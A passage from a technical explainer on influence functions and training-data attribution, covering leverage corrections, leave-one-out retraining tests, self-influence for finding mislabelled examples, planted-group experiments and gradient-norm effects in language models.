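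$$\varepsilon\,\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k g_i=\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i,$$

which is the influence function's answer. With small batches, the example contributes only at the steps that use it, and a short training run cuts the sum off early. The true displacement is then roughly a different matrix times $g_i$, and so is the error. Doubling the gradient doubles both.

An error that grows with the norm can leave the ranking intact. Suppose that deleting one image moves the parameters by 1, deleting another moves them by 20, and the estimate is always 10% too low. The error grows from 0.1 to 2, but the estimates, 0.9 and 18, still rank the images correctly. The distance between the estimated and actual parameters also doesn't show whether the estimate was too large or too small. Liu and Yang prove upper bounds on the error that rise with the gradient norm, but these bounds have the same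 limitation.

The two experiments on digits are therefore compatible. Barshan and colleagues measured how much a deletion changed the model, while Liu and Yang measured the error in the predicted change, and an example can have both a large effect and a large error. The training also differed, as one model had converged and the other saw each image only four or five times, which is further from what the derivation of the influence function assumes.

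Liu and Yang have more direct evidence from language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token in a training text has its own loss and gradient. Liu and Yang took ten tokens from each of ten training texts and retrained a Qwen model with about half a billion parameters, leaving out one token each time. Deleting a token usually moved the parameters by less than 0.0001, and deleting some tokens with large gradients moved them little or not at all. A change of exactly zero is probably due to rounding, since deleting a token with a nonzero gradient should move the parameters at least slightly. They deleted single tokens rather than whole examples, and did not measure the effect on any prediction.

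In a second test, Liu and Yang deleted whole texts. The training data consisted of invented biographies, followed by questions and answers about the people in them. They retrained the model without each of 100 biographies in turn and checked which deletion changed the loss on each answer most. When a person's biography stated the answer outright, such as a telephone number, deleting that biography had the largest effect for every question the model had answered correctly and for 98% of the others.

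With a model of the same size, an influence function with an approximate Hessian ranked the matching biography first for only 45% of the correctly answered questions, and the gradient dot product never did. Liu and Yang report that the rankings kept returning texts containing tokens with large gradients. Here the high ranks do seem wrong, because retraining had shown that a different text was the most influential.

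The results of retraining were much less clear when the model had to reason. In another set of biographies, a text might say that somebody was born on New Year, and the question asked for the date. Deleting the matching biography had the largest effect for only about 13% of the correctly answered questions. Liu and Yang suggest that such answers also depend on other training texts, so no single deletion necessarily has a much larger effect than the others.

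### The exact effect in linear regression

For linear regression, we can calculate the exact effect of deleting training examples and see whether the influence function overestimates or underestimates it. A Newton step approximates the loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current parameters, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that with squared error the loss is already quadratic, so a single step gives the same parameters as retraining.

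Write $A=X^\top X$ and let $e_i$ be the prediction minus the label for example $i$. Without the example, the curvature is $A-x_ix_i^\top$ and the gradient at the old parameters is $-e_i x_i$, because all the gradients together had added up to zero. The Newton step is therefore

$$\theta_{-i}-\theta^*=(A-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_i\,e_i=\frac{A^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the retrained parameters and $h_i=x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage. To check the second equality, multiply $A^{-1}x_i$ by $A-x_ix_i^\top$. The result is $x_i-x_ih_i$, or $(1-h_i)\,x_i$.

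The influence function gives the same expression without the $1-h_i$ in the denominator. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, so in linear regression the influence function never overestimates the shift, and it underestimates it most for the examples with the highest leverage.

In the income survey, the influence function predicts that the mean will fall from 50 to 34 when the top earner is removed. Dividing this predicted fall of 16 by 0.8 gives the actual fall of 20, to a mean of 30. The rescaled estimate of the change in test loss is still 200 too small, because it approximates the curved test loss with a straight line.

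The correction also gives the right answer for the far-out point that almost completely determined a fitted line. At distance 100, the influence function predicts that deleting the point will raise the slope by about 0.01. The point's leverage is about 0.99, so the true change is 101 times as large, and the slope returns to 1.

The raw ranking can therefore place high-leverage examples too low. If one example has a score of 10 and a leverage of 0.1, and another has a score of 8 and a leverage of 0.5, the corrected scores are 11 and 16. An example whose gradient is large only because of its residual keeps nearly the same score, because its leverage is low.

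### Corrected estimates in logistic regression

In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a Newton step only approximates the result of retraining. The rescaled influence functions of Rubinstein and Hopkins take this step for one example at a time, which again means dividing by $1-h_i$. Confidently misclassified examples usually have low leverage, so the correction changes their estimated influence little. It can have a much larger effect on inputs with large norms and predicted probabilities near one half, which also have large gradients.

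Without a penalty on large parameters, the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples, so the correction is much larger for some data sets than for others. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's data sets has 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, so the average would be 0.013 and the correction just over 1%. Their spam filter has 3,294 features and 4,137 messages, so the average would be 0.8, and an example with that leverage would have five times its estimated effect. Their models include a mild penalty, which lowers these figures.

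They also tested the effect of removing a single mislabelled image. They added a test photograph from a task that separates cars from trucks to the training data with the wrong label. Then they compared the predicted and actual changes in the model's output for that photograph when they removed the mislabelled copy, and repeated this for other photographs. The influence function tended to underestimate the effect of removing these influential examples, while the rescaled version came much closer.

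The correction factor also helps Rubinstein and Hopkins explain why influence functions often rank removals correctly even when they greatly underestimate their effects. If most examples have similar leverage, leaving out the factor shrinks every estimate by about the same proportion, which preserves their order. When leverage varies, the ranking can also be wrong. On photographs of cats and dogs, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of images chosen in several ways, such as at random or by similarity. The influence function ranked some of these groups incorrectly, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

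The later analysis by Rubinstein and Hopkins calculates how fast these errors shrink as the data grows. It covers logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ features drawn from a bell curve, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average errors in the parameters after deleting one example are

$$\frac{d}{n^2}\ \text{ for a Newton step}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^{3/2}}{n^2}\ \text{ for the influence function}.$$

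The deletion moves the parameters by about $\sqrt d/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$, the average leverage. With a million examples and 100 features, that is one part in 10,000, and the error of a Newton step is about ten times smaller.

These rates are of little use for understanding outliers, because Gaussian inputs in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. Rubinstein and Hopkins call their setting a deliberately simple toy model. For an example far from the rest, its own leverage is a better guide to the error than the average.

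### Single deletions in neural networks

In a network, deleting one example out of thousands usually changes a prediction very little, while changing the random seed can change it a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that influence itself varies significantly across seeds. If a deletion raises the test loss by 0.01 and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, it takes about 800 training runs with the example and 800 without it to make the effect twice its standard error. Fixing the seed removes part of this variation, but the result then describes only that one run.

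Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reduced the problem by starting each retraining from the finished model rather than from random parameters. They began with a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on measurements of iris flowers. It was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, which avoided approximation errors. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining for the top sixth of the training examples.

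With weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the predicted parameter shifts were often far from the real ones. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower in deeper networks. Basu and colleagues link the effect of depth to sharper curvature in the training loss, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

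In another experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of the handwritten digits and chose test images with high loss. For each test image, they removed one training image at a time and retrained, using the 100 training images with the highest scores and 100 around the 30th percentile. With weight decay, the estimates matched the effects of retraining well for the top images but much less well for the lower ones. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both groups.

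That result is compatible with the finding that errors grow with the gradient norm, because the two experiments use different measures. A correlation depends on how large the errors are compared with the differences between the examples' scores. The top 100 scores vary widely, so even fairly large errors may leave their order intact. Scores around the 30th percentile are nearly equal, so small errors can change their order. The top of a ranking can therefore have the largest errors and still be its most reliable part, at least in a small network with weight decay.

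Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the retraining results were noisy and could be inaccurate, which they attribute partly to how the model trains and converges. A low correlation between influence estimates and such noisy results does not by itself show that the estimates are wrong.

### What the score measures in a network

Bae and colleagues broke the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

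- The estimate describes a small move from the trained parameters, while retraining from the start may end at a different minimum.
- Damping holds the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Many networks have not finished training, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

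Bae and colleagues measured each part as a difference in the network's outputs. In every kind of network they tried, from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the first three parts were larger than the last two. They call those three parts gaps rather than errors because they arise from a difference between the question retraining answers and the one an influence function answers. For example, training for longer changes predictions whether or not anyone deletes an example. An influence function leaves that change out, which is useful for someone who wants to know the effect of the example itself.

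They then defined the quantity that influence functions do approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. To find the effect of deleting $z$, one starts from $\theta^s$ and minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The term $D_j$ measures how far the prediction on training example $j$ has moved from the finished network's prediction. The second term favors a higher loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The procedure therefore makes the network fit $z$ less well while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

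Bae and colleagues compared the influence function with this quantity and with two kinds of retraining. They trained networks on a tenth of the handwritten digits and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the original starting point | Retrained from the finished network | Response function |
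|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated lists would often have correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction. None of the figures in the first column differs clearly from zero. Agreement with the response function is much stronger, though only moderate for LeNet. For a logistic regression, the rank correlation with ordinary leave-one-out retraining was 0.99.

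These results partly conflict with those of Basu and colleagues. Bae and colleagues did not find a strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts, and their straight-line approximation improved as networks became wider, whereas the match with retraining had worsened with width in the iris experiment. Both findings can be true, because a wide network may respond almost linearly to a small change and still reach a different minimum when it trains again.

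A high rank therefore has a narrower meaning in a network than in logistic regression. If the example has a large gradient, making the network fit it less well would change many other predictions, even when trying to keep them the same. But a network trained without the example would not necessarily make different predictions. The 20 examples were also chosen at random, so most probably had small gradients. An example with a very large gradient would move the network further, where a linear approximation is less accurate, and this experiment did not test how well the estimate works there.

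### Why groups need a separate test

Deleting examples one at a time can miss a group with a large combined effect. In the earlier example, the line has slope 1 and the squared $x$-values of its points add up to 100. Suppose we add several identical points at distance 10, all with label 0.

| Copies | Slope with all of them | Gradient norm of each copy | Effect of deleting one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of deleting all |
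|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Ten copies together determine the slope almost completely, but deleting one of them changes it by less than 0.01. The copies pull the line towards themselves, which shrinks all their residuals and gradients. A raw influence ranking therefore places each copy lower than it would place the same point if it appeared only once.

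Correcting the individual scores doesn't solve this. The rescaled influence function gives the exact effect of each single deletion here, but the scores of ten copies still add up to only a tenth of the effect of deleting all ten. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem on the accuracy of such sums assumes that the removed examples point in nearly unrelated directions, but copies all point in the same direction. A Newton step for the whole group would be exact in this case, but it requires a new calculation for every group.

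Another approach trains many models on random subsets of the data and averages the difference an example makes. Suppose either of two near-duplicate images is enough for a correct prediction. Deleting one from the full data set leaves the prediction correct. If each subset includes every image with probability one half, the first image makes a difference whenever the second is absent, which is half the time. With ten near-duplicates, the first makes a difference only when the other nine are absent, which happens in an average of one subset out of 512.

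This kind of averaging therefore gives most credit to examples with few substitutes. These could be close matches to an unusual test input, or outliers that affect many predictions. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which kind is more common. Datamodels also use random subsets, and hard-to-classify images recurred in their lists for dogs and fish, which suggests that outliers get at least some of the credit.

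### Removing groups from CIFAR-10

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested group removal on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each pair, they trained a network on the other eight classes, then trained it further on 10,000 images to tell the two classes apart. They picked a test image that the network misclassified in 10% to 20% of such runs, so that a small change in the training data could have a visible effect.

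Each influence method then ranked the training images for that test image. Hammoudeh and Lowd removed a given percentage from the top of the ranking and trained 20 new networks on the rest. The more of these networks misclassified the test image, the better the ranking had identified the images that supported the correct answer. They repeated this 30 times for each pair of classes, for a total of 3,000 networks for each method and percentage.

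Removing the top-ranked images raised the error rate more than removing random ones. This held for influence functions and TracIn, both with raw gradients and with gradients scaled to unit length. At every percentage removed, the unit-length versions raised the error rate at least as much as the raw ones. Scaling each layer's gradient separately worked best overall, though GAS, the unit-gradient version of TracInCP, was slightly ahead when a large share of the data was removed.

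Unit-gradient influence functions and GAS performed about equally well when up to 5% of the data was removed. Beyond 10%, the influence functions stopped improving and their lead over the raw version narrowed, while GAS continued to improve and kept its lead over TracIn and TracInCP. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute the difference to the additional gradient information GAS uses from throughout training.

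The result fits their argument that members of an influential group keep one another's losses low, as the identical points on a line do, and so rank too low unless one divides by the norm. Dividing by the norm helped much more in a test where Hammoudeh and Lowd planted a group of digits among photographs, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that the benefit does not depend on planted data.

Class imbalance may explain some of the advantage over random removal. Influence rankings tend to put images with the test image's label near the top, so removing the top 10% could take out up to 1,000 of the 5,000 images in that class. A network trained on the remaining images would lean towards the other class, regardless of which images were removed from the first. Removing random images from the same class would have been a stricter comparison. The imbalance matters less when comparing raw and unit-length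 rankings, though these may also differ in how many images they remove from each class.

The experiment does not contradict the leave-one-out results for handwritten digits. Removing one badly fitted image can change a prediction more than removing any one member of a group, even though removing the whole group changes it more. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured errors only on the chosen test image, so we can't tell from their figures whether removing the images with large gradients harmed other predictions more.

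## Planted and mislabelled examples

Another way to test a ranking is to alter some of the training data and see where the altered examples appear. Researchers have changed labels at random and planted groups of images unlike the rest of the data. Wrong labels produce large gradients, which helps the ranking find mislabelled examples. But a planted group that the model has learned well has gradients close to zero, so examples with larger gradients can rank above it.

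### Finding wrong labels by self-influence

An example with a wrong label contradicts the examples that resemble it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such an example "one of its kind". No other example helps lower its loss, so the model can learn its label only from the example itself, which makes its self-influence high.

Koh and Liang tested this on a spam filter, a logistic regression on the words of 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong label. Over 40 repetitions, this repaired the data with fewer checks than going through the emails in order of loss or at random.

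The formula suggests why self-influence could do better than loss. In logistic regression it equals

$$(p-y)^2\;x^\top H^{-1}x,$$

and the loss depends only on the first factor. The second is large for an email with words that few other emails contain. If such an email has a wrong label, it can pull the model towards itself and so lower its own loss. Suppose one email has a residual of 0.9 and a second factor of 100, and another has a residual of 0.5 and a second factor of 1,000. Their losses are 2.3 and 0.69, but their self-influences are 81 and 250. Sorting by self-influence puts the second email first, which is right if its loss is low only because the model trained on it.

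Bae and colleagues ran a similar test on a network with two hidden layers. They took a tenth of the MNIST digits and gave random labels to 10% of them. Checking the 20% of images with the highest self-influence found over 80% of the wrong labels, whereas checking a random 20% would find 20% of them. According to the blog post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, the top 10% contained about 60% of the wrong labels, so roughly four in ten of those images had correct labels.

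Influence scores for this kind of network hardly correlated with leave-one-out retraining, so scores can be useful for finding wrong labels even when they don't predict the effect of deleting an example. The blog post lists mislabel detection as one of the few outside checks that influence functions have passed on neural networks. But Bae and colleagues compared self-influence only with checking examples at random, so their result does not show that self-influence finds more errors than the loss or the gradient norm, which take much less compute.

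### Comparison with loss and gradient norm

Other researchers have included these simpler scores. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) adds sorting by loss to its mislabel test as a "simple but effective baseline". In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) leave out the Hessian and look for outliers among the training gradients. They either pick the gradients with the largest norms or use an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds points that can be separated from the rest with a few random splits.

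They first trained a small network on 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them with wrong labels. Flagging the points with the longest gradients as mislabelled classified 98% of all points correctly. The isolation forest classified 96% correctly, and various influence scores between 82% and 90%. For comparison, calling every point clean would be 92% correct. If each method flagged 25 points, an accuracy of 82% would mean that it found none of the wrong labels, and 98% that it found all 20.

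Most of the influence scores in this comparison were also at a disadvantage because they summed each point's effect on the losses of the whole training set. At an exact minimum of the training loss, that sum is zero for every point because the training gradients cancel. The two self-influence scores did not have this problem and reached 82% and 90%.

The more realistic test used photographs labelled by crowd workers, whose mistakes were not planted. Chhabra and colleagues used each score to choose 5% of the training images to remove, retrained a ResNet-34 on the rest and measured its accuracy on clean test images. The table gives this accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The first three columns are versions of CIFAR-10 with different shares of wrong labels. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating the inverse Hessian.

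| Images removed | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Lowest probability for the given label | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Highest self-influence (LiSSA) | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| Highest self-influence (DataInf) | 91.41 | 89.81 | 83.15 | 60.56 |
| Longest gradient | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |

Sorting by the probability of the given label produces the same order as sorting by loss. It did better than both self-influence scores in the second and third columns, and sorting by gradient length did better than both in every column but the third. Most of the differences are about a percentage point or less. The advantage of self-influence over loss that Koh and Liang found for logistic regression therefore does not carry over reliably to a large network with real label errors.

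Self-influence can also fail almost completely to find wrong labels. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports a test on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them with random labels. Finding 80% of the wrong labels with influence functions required checking 75% of the images, which is hardly better than checking at random. This is probably because a network can memorise such a small dataset, including the wrong labels. The mislabelled images then have small residuals, and therefore small self-influence.

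Dividing out the gradient norm is a bad idea when looking for mislabelled examples. In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) ranked training texts by how much they harmed predictions on a small set of correctly labelled texts. When the list of suspected errors covered at least 15% of the data, gradient cosine found fewer errors than versions of the other scores that treated each class separately. Nguyen and colleagues explain that wrong labels tend to produce gradients with large norms, which the cosine ignores.

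However, the cosine also removes the lengths of the correctly labelled reference texts' gradients, which is useful because a score averaged over many reference texts can depend mostly on the few with the longest gradients. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest scaling the reference gradients, but not the training gradients, to unit length.

### Errors that many examples share

Random label changes are convenient, but real labelling errors often follow a pattern. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) test both random and patterned errors in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. Their tests include labels from imperfect hand-written rules, which can repeat one mistake on many similar inputs.

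Wrong labels are harder to find when the same error is repeated across similar inputs. Suppose a logistic regression cannot distinguish between the inputs in a group, and a share $s$ of them is wrongly labelled "4". Without a penalty on large parameters, the model gives "4" probability $s$, so the wrongly labelled examples have residuals of size $1-s$ and the others have residuals of size $s$. A single wrong label in a group of 100 has a residual of 0.99. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the wrong ones have residuals of 0.8 and the correct ones 0.2. If more than half are wrong, the correctly labelled examples have the longer gradients.

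In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network misclassified, rather than by its self-influence. At one threshold, this flagged almost 90% of the relabelled nines and 0.40% of the other images, or about 1,070 wrong labels and 40 false alarms.

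The method did much less well on chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive diagnoses of fluid around the lungs to negative. Of the ten training images ranked most harmful for one misclassified X-ray, three had changed labels and some had odd patterns or artefacts. The share of all labels changed was lower than the 20% they compare this result with, because they changed only positive labels. If half the labels were positive, the share would be 10%, and ten random images would include three or more changed ones about 7% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and that using only the last layer's Hessian may have made the scores less reliable.

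Unusual examples with correct labels also cause false alarms. George and colleagues point out that where data is scarce, it is hard to tell a wrong label from a rare but useful example. They cite evidence that these rare examples account for the last few per cent of accuracy in the best classifiers and provide most of the information about small subgroups. Deleting every example with high self-influence could therefore make a model worse for those subgroups, so a person needs to check the list first.

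Koh and Liang also describe a case where a few correctly labelled examples rightly rank first. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of whom had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those test children, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients in the ranking. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child.

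The children's scores probably stayed high for two reasons. Only four patients determined the coefficient for being a child, so the inverse Hessian amplified their gradients in that direction. Their outcomes also conflicted, so the model could not fit them all well.

### A planted group that standard scores miss

Hammoudeh and Lowd planted a group without any such conflict. They started with 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, all labelled "airplane". They trained 30 ResNet9 networks from different random starting points, and the networks always classified test zeros as aeroplanes.

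To make sure that the photographs alone would not have had this effect, they chose frogs and aeroplanes from the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained only on this pair misclassified 47.5% of MNIST digits, the closest of any pair to the 50% expected by chance. The planted zeros therefore decided how the networks classified test zeros, and a good explanation of that classification should rank them first.

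For each network, Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked all 10,150 training images by their estimated influence on one random test zero. They used influence functions, TracIn, TracInCP and representer points. The representer-point score multiplies a training example's residual by the dot product of its last-layer features with those of the test input. None of the four methods consistently ranked planted zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs there, although the networks had classified the test zero as an aeroplane.

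They graded each whole ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. At each point in the list, counting from the top, precision is the share of the images so far that are planted, and recall is the share of all planted images that have already appeared. The area is roughly the average of the precision at each planted image. If three planted images ranked first, second and tenth, the precisions would be 1, 1 and 0.3, and the average 0.77. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of Hammoudeh and Lowd's data scores about 0.015, the share of images that are planted.

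This measure drops sharply when false alarms rank near the top. If 150 photographs rank first, followed by all the planted zeros, a planted zero outranks a random photograph 98.5% of the time, but the area is only about 0.31.

### Why the planted gradients vanish

At the start of training, the network has not learned the zeros, so their gradients are not especially small. Training on one zero makes the network more likely to classify the others as aeroplanes, because they look alike and have the same label, so the 150 images lower one another's losses. By the end of training, their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of many photographs. The gradient contains the residual as a factor, so it shrinks with the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the median gradient norms of the two sets of images throughout training and found that their ratio closely followed the losses.

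A simplified calculation shows how group size matters. Suppose $N$ identical examples share a margin $m$, which starts at zero and rises at a rate equal to the sum of their residuals:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{N}{1+e^{m}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m+e^{m}=1+Nt.$$

At $t=1$, a lone example has a margin of 0.44 and a residual of 0.39. With 150 copies, the margin is 4.98 and each residual is 0.0068, about 57 times smaller. Together the copies affect the model much more than the lone example does, but each copy has a much shorter gradient because of the low-loss penalty.

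The low scores may still be correct estimates of leave-one-out effects. Deleting one zero leaves 149 others, which would almost certainly be enough for the same classification, so the effect of deleting any one zero is probably close to nothing. A ranking of single deletions is therefore not a list of what the prediction depends on. The frogs are harder to interpret, because Hammoudeh and Lowd did not retrain the networks without them to see whether they affected the test zero.

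One alternative is to score sets of examples directly, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) do in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They measure how much more uncertain a prediction would become without the set, and intend this to credit examples for resolving uncertainty rather than for having wrong labels. For single examples, their approximation agrees with classical influence scores.

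### Scores from the final model and from the whole of training

TracIn and TracInCP did much better than influence functions and representer points, by up to a factor of ten in area. Influence functions and representer points use only the finished network, in which the planted zeros may already have almost no loss. TracIn and TracInCP also include early training, when the network was still learning the zeros and their gradients were larger.

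TracIn multiplies the training and test gradients at each checkpoint, so the checkpoints before the network has learned to classify the test zero count most. If the test zero has the same margin as the 150 planted copies, the same calculation gives a rough estimate of 0.14 for the copies' average residual with this weighting, about 20 times the value at the end of training. A photograph whose residual stays at 0.5 throughout training still has a larger average, which is consistent with TracInCP giving the best of the standard rankings but not a good one.

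TracInCP also did better than TracIn, although TracIn follows the training steps more closely. TracIn scores an example only on the batches that contain it, and losses can change greatly between batches. Within the third pass through the data, the median loss of the planted zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. A zero in an early batch could therefore get a far higher score than a nearly identical one in a later batch. TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint, which removes this effect of batch order.

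Whole-training scores are also better at finding wrong labels, since a network may have memorised the mislabelled examples by the end of training. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a model trained on correct data gave the highest probability. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, correcting the errors TracIn found among CIFAR images improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found. *f-INE* (2025) reports a smaller difference on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, where TracIn found about 4% more of the wrong labels than influence functions did.

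### What unit gradients recover

Scaling each gradient to unit length removes the low-loss penalty, and it improved all four scores on the planted zeros. The score that improved most had a 25-fold gain in area. The area cannot exceed 1, so that score started at 0.04 or less, not far above the 0.015 of a random ranking. With unit gradients, the top five images were consistently digits.

GAS, the version of TracInCP that scales gradients to unit length, did best by a wide margin, so checkpoints from throughout training still help after the norms are removed. This may be because small disturbances can greatly change the direction of a gradient that is close to zero, and scaling that gradient to unit length enlarges the disturbances along with the rest. Earlier checkpoints may give a clearer direction.

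### How far the planted test generalises

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed the task to be "unrealistically easy". The failure of the standard scores is therefore more serious, since a score that misses 150 digits among photographs may well miss subtler groups. The success of unit gradients is also less impressive, because white digits on a black background look nothing like frogs or aeroplanes, and a search for images with similar pixels would probably have found them without the network. A harder test would add digits that look like the planted ones but do not affect the prediction, and check whether the score ranks them lower.

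Harder tests with unit-length scores give mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues searched a language model's training text for sentences with a particular grammatical construction, removed all they found, and kept only the test sentences that the model then got wrong. Next, they ranked five million sentences sampled from the full training text by how much more each supported the correct version of a test sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one. The share of the top ten with the right construction was as high as 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time.

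A sentence without the construction can still be relevant, so these shares understate how many of the top-ranked sentences helped. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But when Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts instead of grammar, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as a city and a date. They attribute this error to unit scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short text.

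## Language models and diffusion models

In a classifier, a very large gradient usually belongs to an example the model fits badly. Generative models have other sources of large gradients. In a language model, the size of the gradient depends on the text's length and sometimes on a few of its words. In a diffusion model, it depends on the random amount of noise added to the picture during training. Dividing each gradient by its norm removes some of this variation, but the gradient's direction can also reflect things that have little to do with content, such as the format of an answer.

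### Tokens and text length

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss on a text of $m$ tokens is usually the average of the token losses, so its gradient is the average of the token gradients:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_j.$$

An ordinary text can therefore have a large gradient because of one name or number that the model could not have guessed.

Suppose a biography of 100 tokens contains a telephone number of 20 tokens, and the test question asks for that number. The 20 token gradients for the number have length 1 and point the same way as the test gradient. The other 80 are at right angles to the test gradient and to one another. Of these, 79 have length 1, and one, for a rare word, has length 100. The cosine between the biography's gradient and the test gradient is then

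$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{100^2+20^2+79}}\approx 0.20.$$

If the rare word's gradient had length 1 like the others, the cosine would be 0.91. The raw dot product is the same in both cases, because the rare word contributes nothing to it. Dividing by the norm of the whole text therefore lets an irrelevant word lower the right biography's score.

The number of tokens also affects the gradient norm. If an answer has $m$ tokens whose gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the sum of the gradients has length $\sqrt m$ and their average has length $1/\sqrt m$. For an answer of 100 tokens, these lengths are 10 and 0.1, while a one-token answer has a gradient of length 1 either way. A raw dot product can therefore favour long answers if the software adds up the token losses, and short answers if it averages them.

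LESS selects training examples to prepare a language model for a particular task. It compares gradients at several checkpoints and keeps the 5% of examples that best match the task. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) says that LESS uses cosine similarity so that long answers do not dominate through their norms. The paper also cites a later finding that the size of LESS's influence scores follows answer length.

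Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, applied influence functions to models with up to eight billion parameters. They ranked passages from a billion tokens of web text, compressing each gradient to far fewer dimensions to make the computation feasible. Raw scores often ranked outliers with large gradient norms first, so the researchers switched to $\ell$-relative influence, which divides each score by a measure of the passage's self-influence.

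Most of the resulting lists look sensible for the two better models, Llama 3 and GPT-2 XL. When Llama 3 wrote about a product for manipulating dreams, the top passage was about inducing lucid dreams. But for a tweet about environmental degradation, the top passage advertised a safe-driving competition in Seattle.

A failure with a third model, Pythia-1.4B, may come from tokens in the test text. The model answered a prompt about American healthcare with two sentences and then a meaningless web address. Choe and colleagues suspect that this address dominated the gradient of the answer, and two of the three top passages they show consist mostly of web addresses. If so, dividing by the training example's norm could not have prevented the failure, because the test gradient itself would point towards web addresses. This single suspected case doesn't show how common the problem is.

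### Scaling each token's gradient

Liu and Yang correct the norm at the level of tokens. Their method, HAIF, scales each token gradient of a training text to length 1, adds them up and scales the sum to length 1:

$$g_{\text{test}}^\top\,\frac{\sum_j \hat g_j}{\big\|\sum_j \hat g_j\big\|},\qquad \hat g_j=\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}.$$

It uses only the finished model and needs no Hessian. In the telephone number example, it gives the biography the higher cosine, 0.91.

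They tested HAIF on their two sets of invented biographies, one that states the answers and one that requires the model to infer them. A method succeeds if it ranks the right person's biography first, and only questions the model answered correctly count. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Best rival" is the best of the other influence scores they tried, usually relative influence.

| Model | Stated: gradient cosine | Stated: best rival | Stated: HAIF | Inferred: best rival | Inferred: HAIF |
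|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 325 million parameters | 6.7 | 23.5 | 71.0 | 9.3 | 47.4 |
| GPT-2, 737 million | 10.4 | 17.1 | 87.7 | 18.4 | 64.3 |
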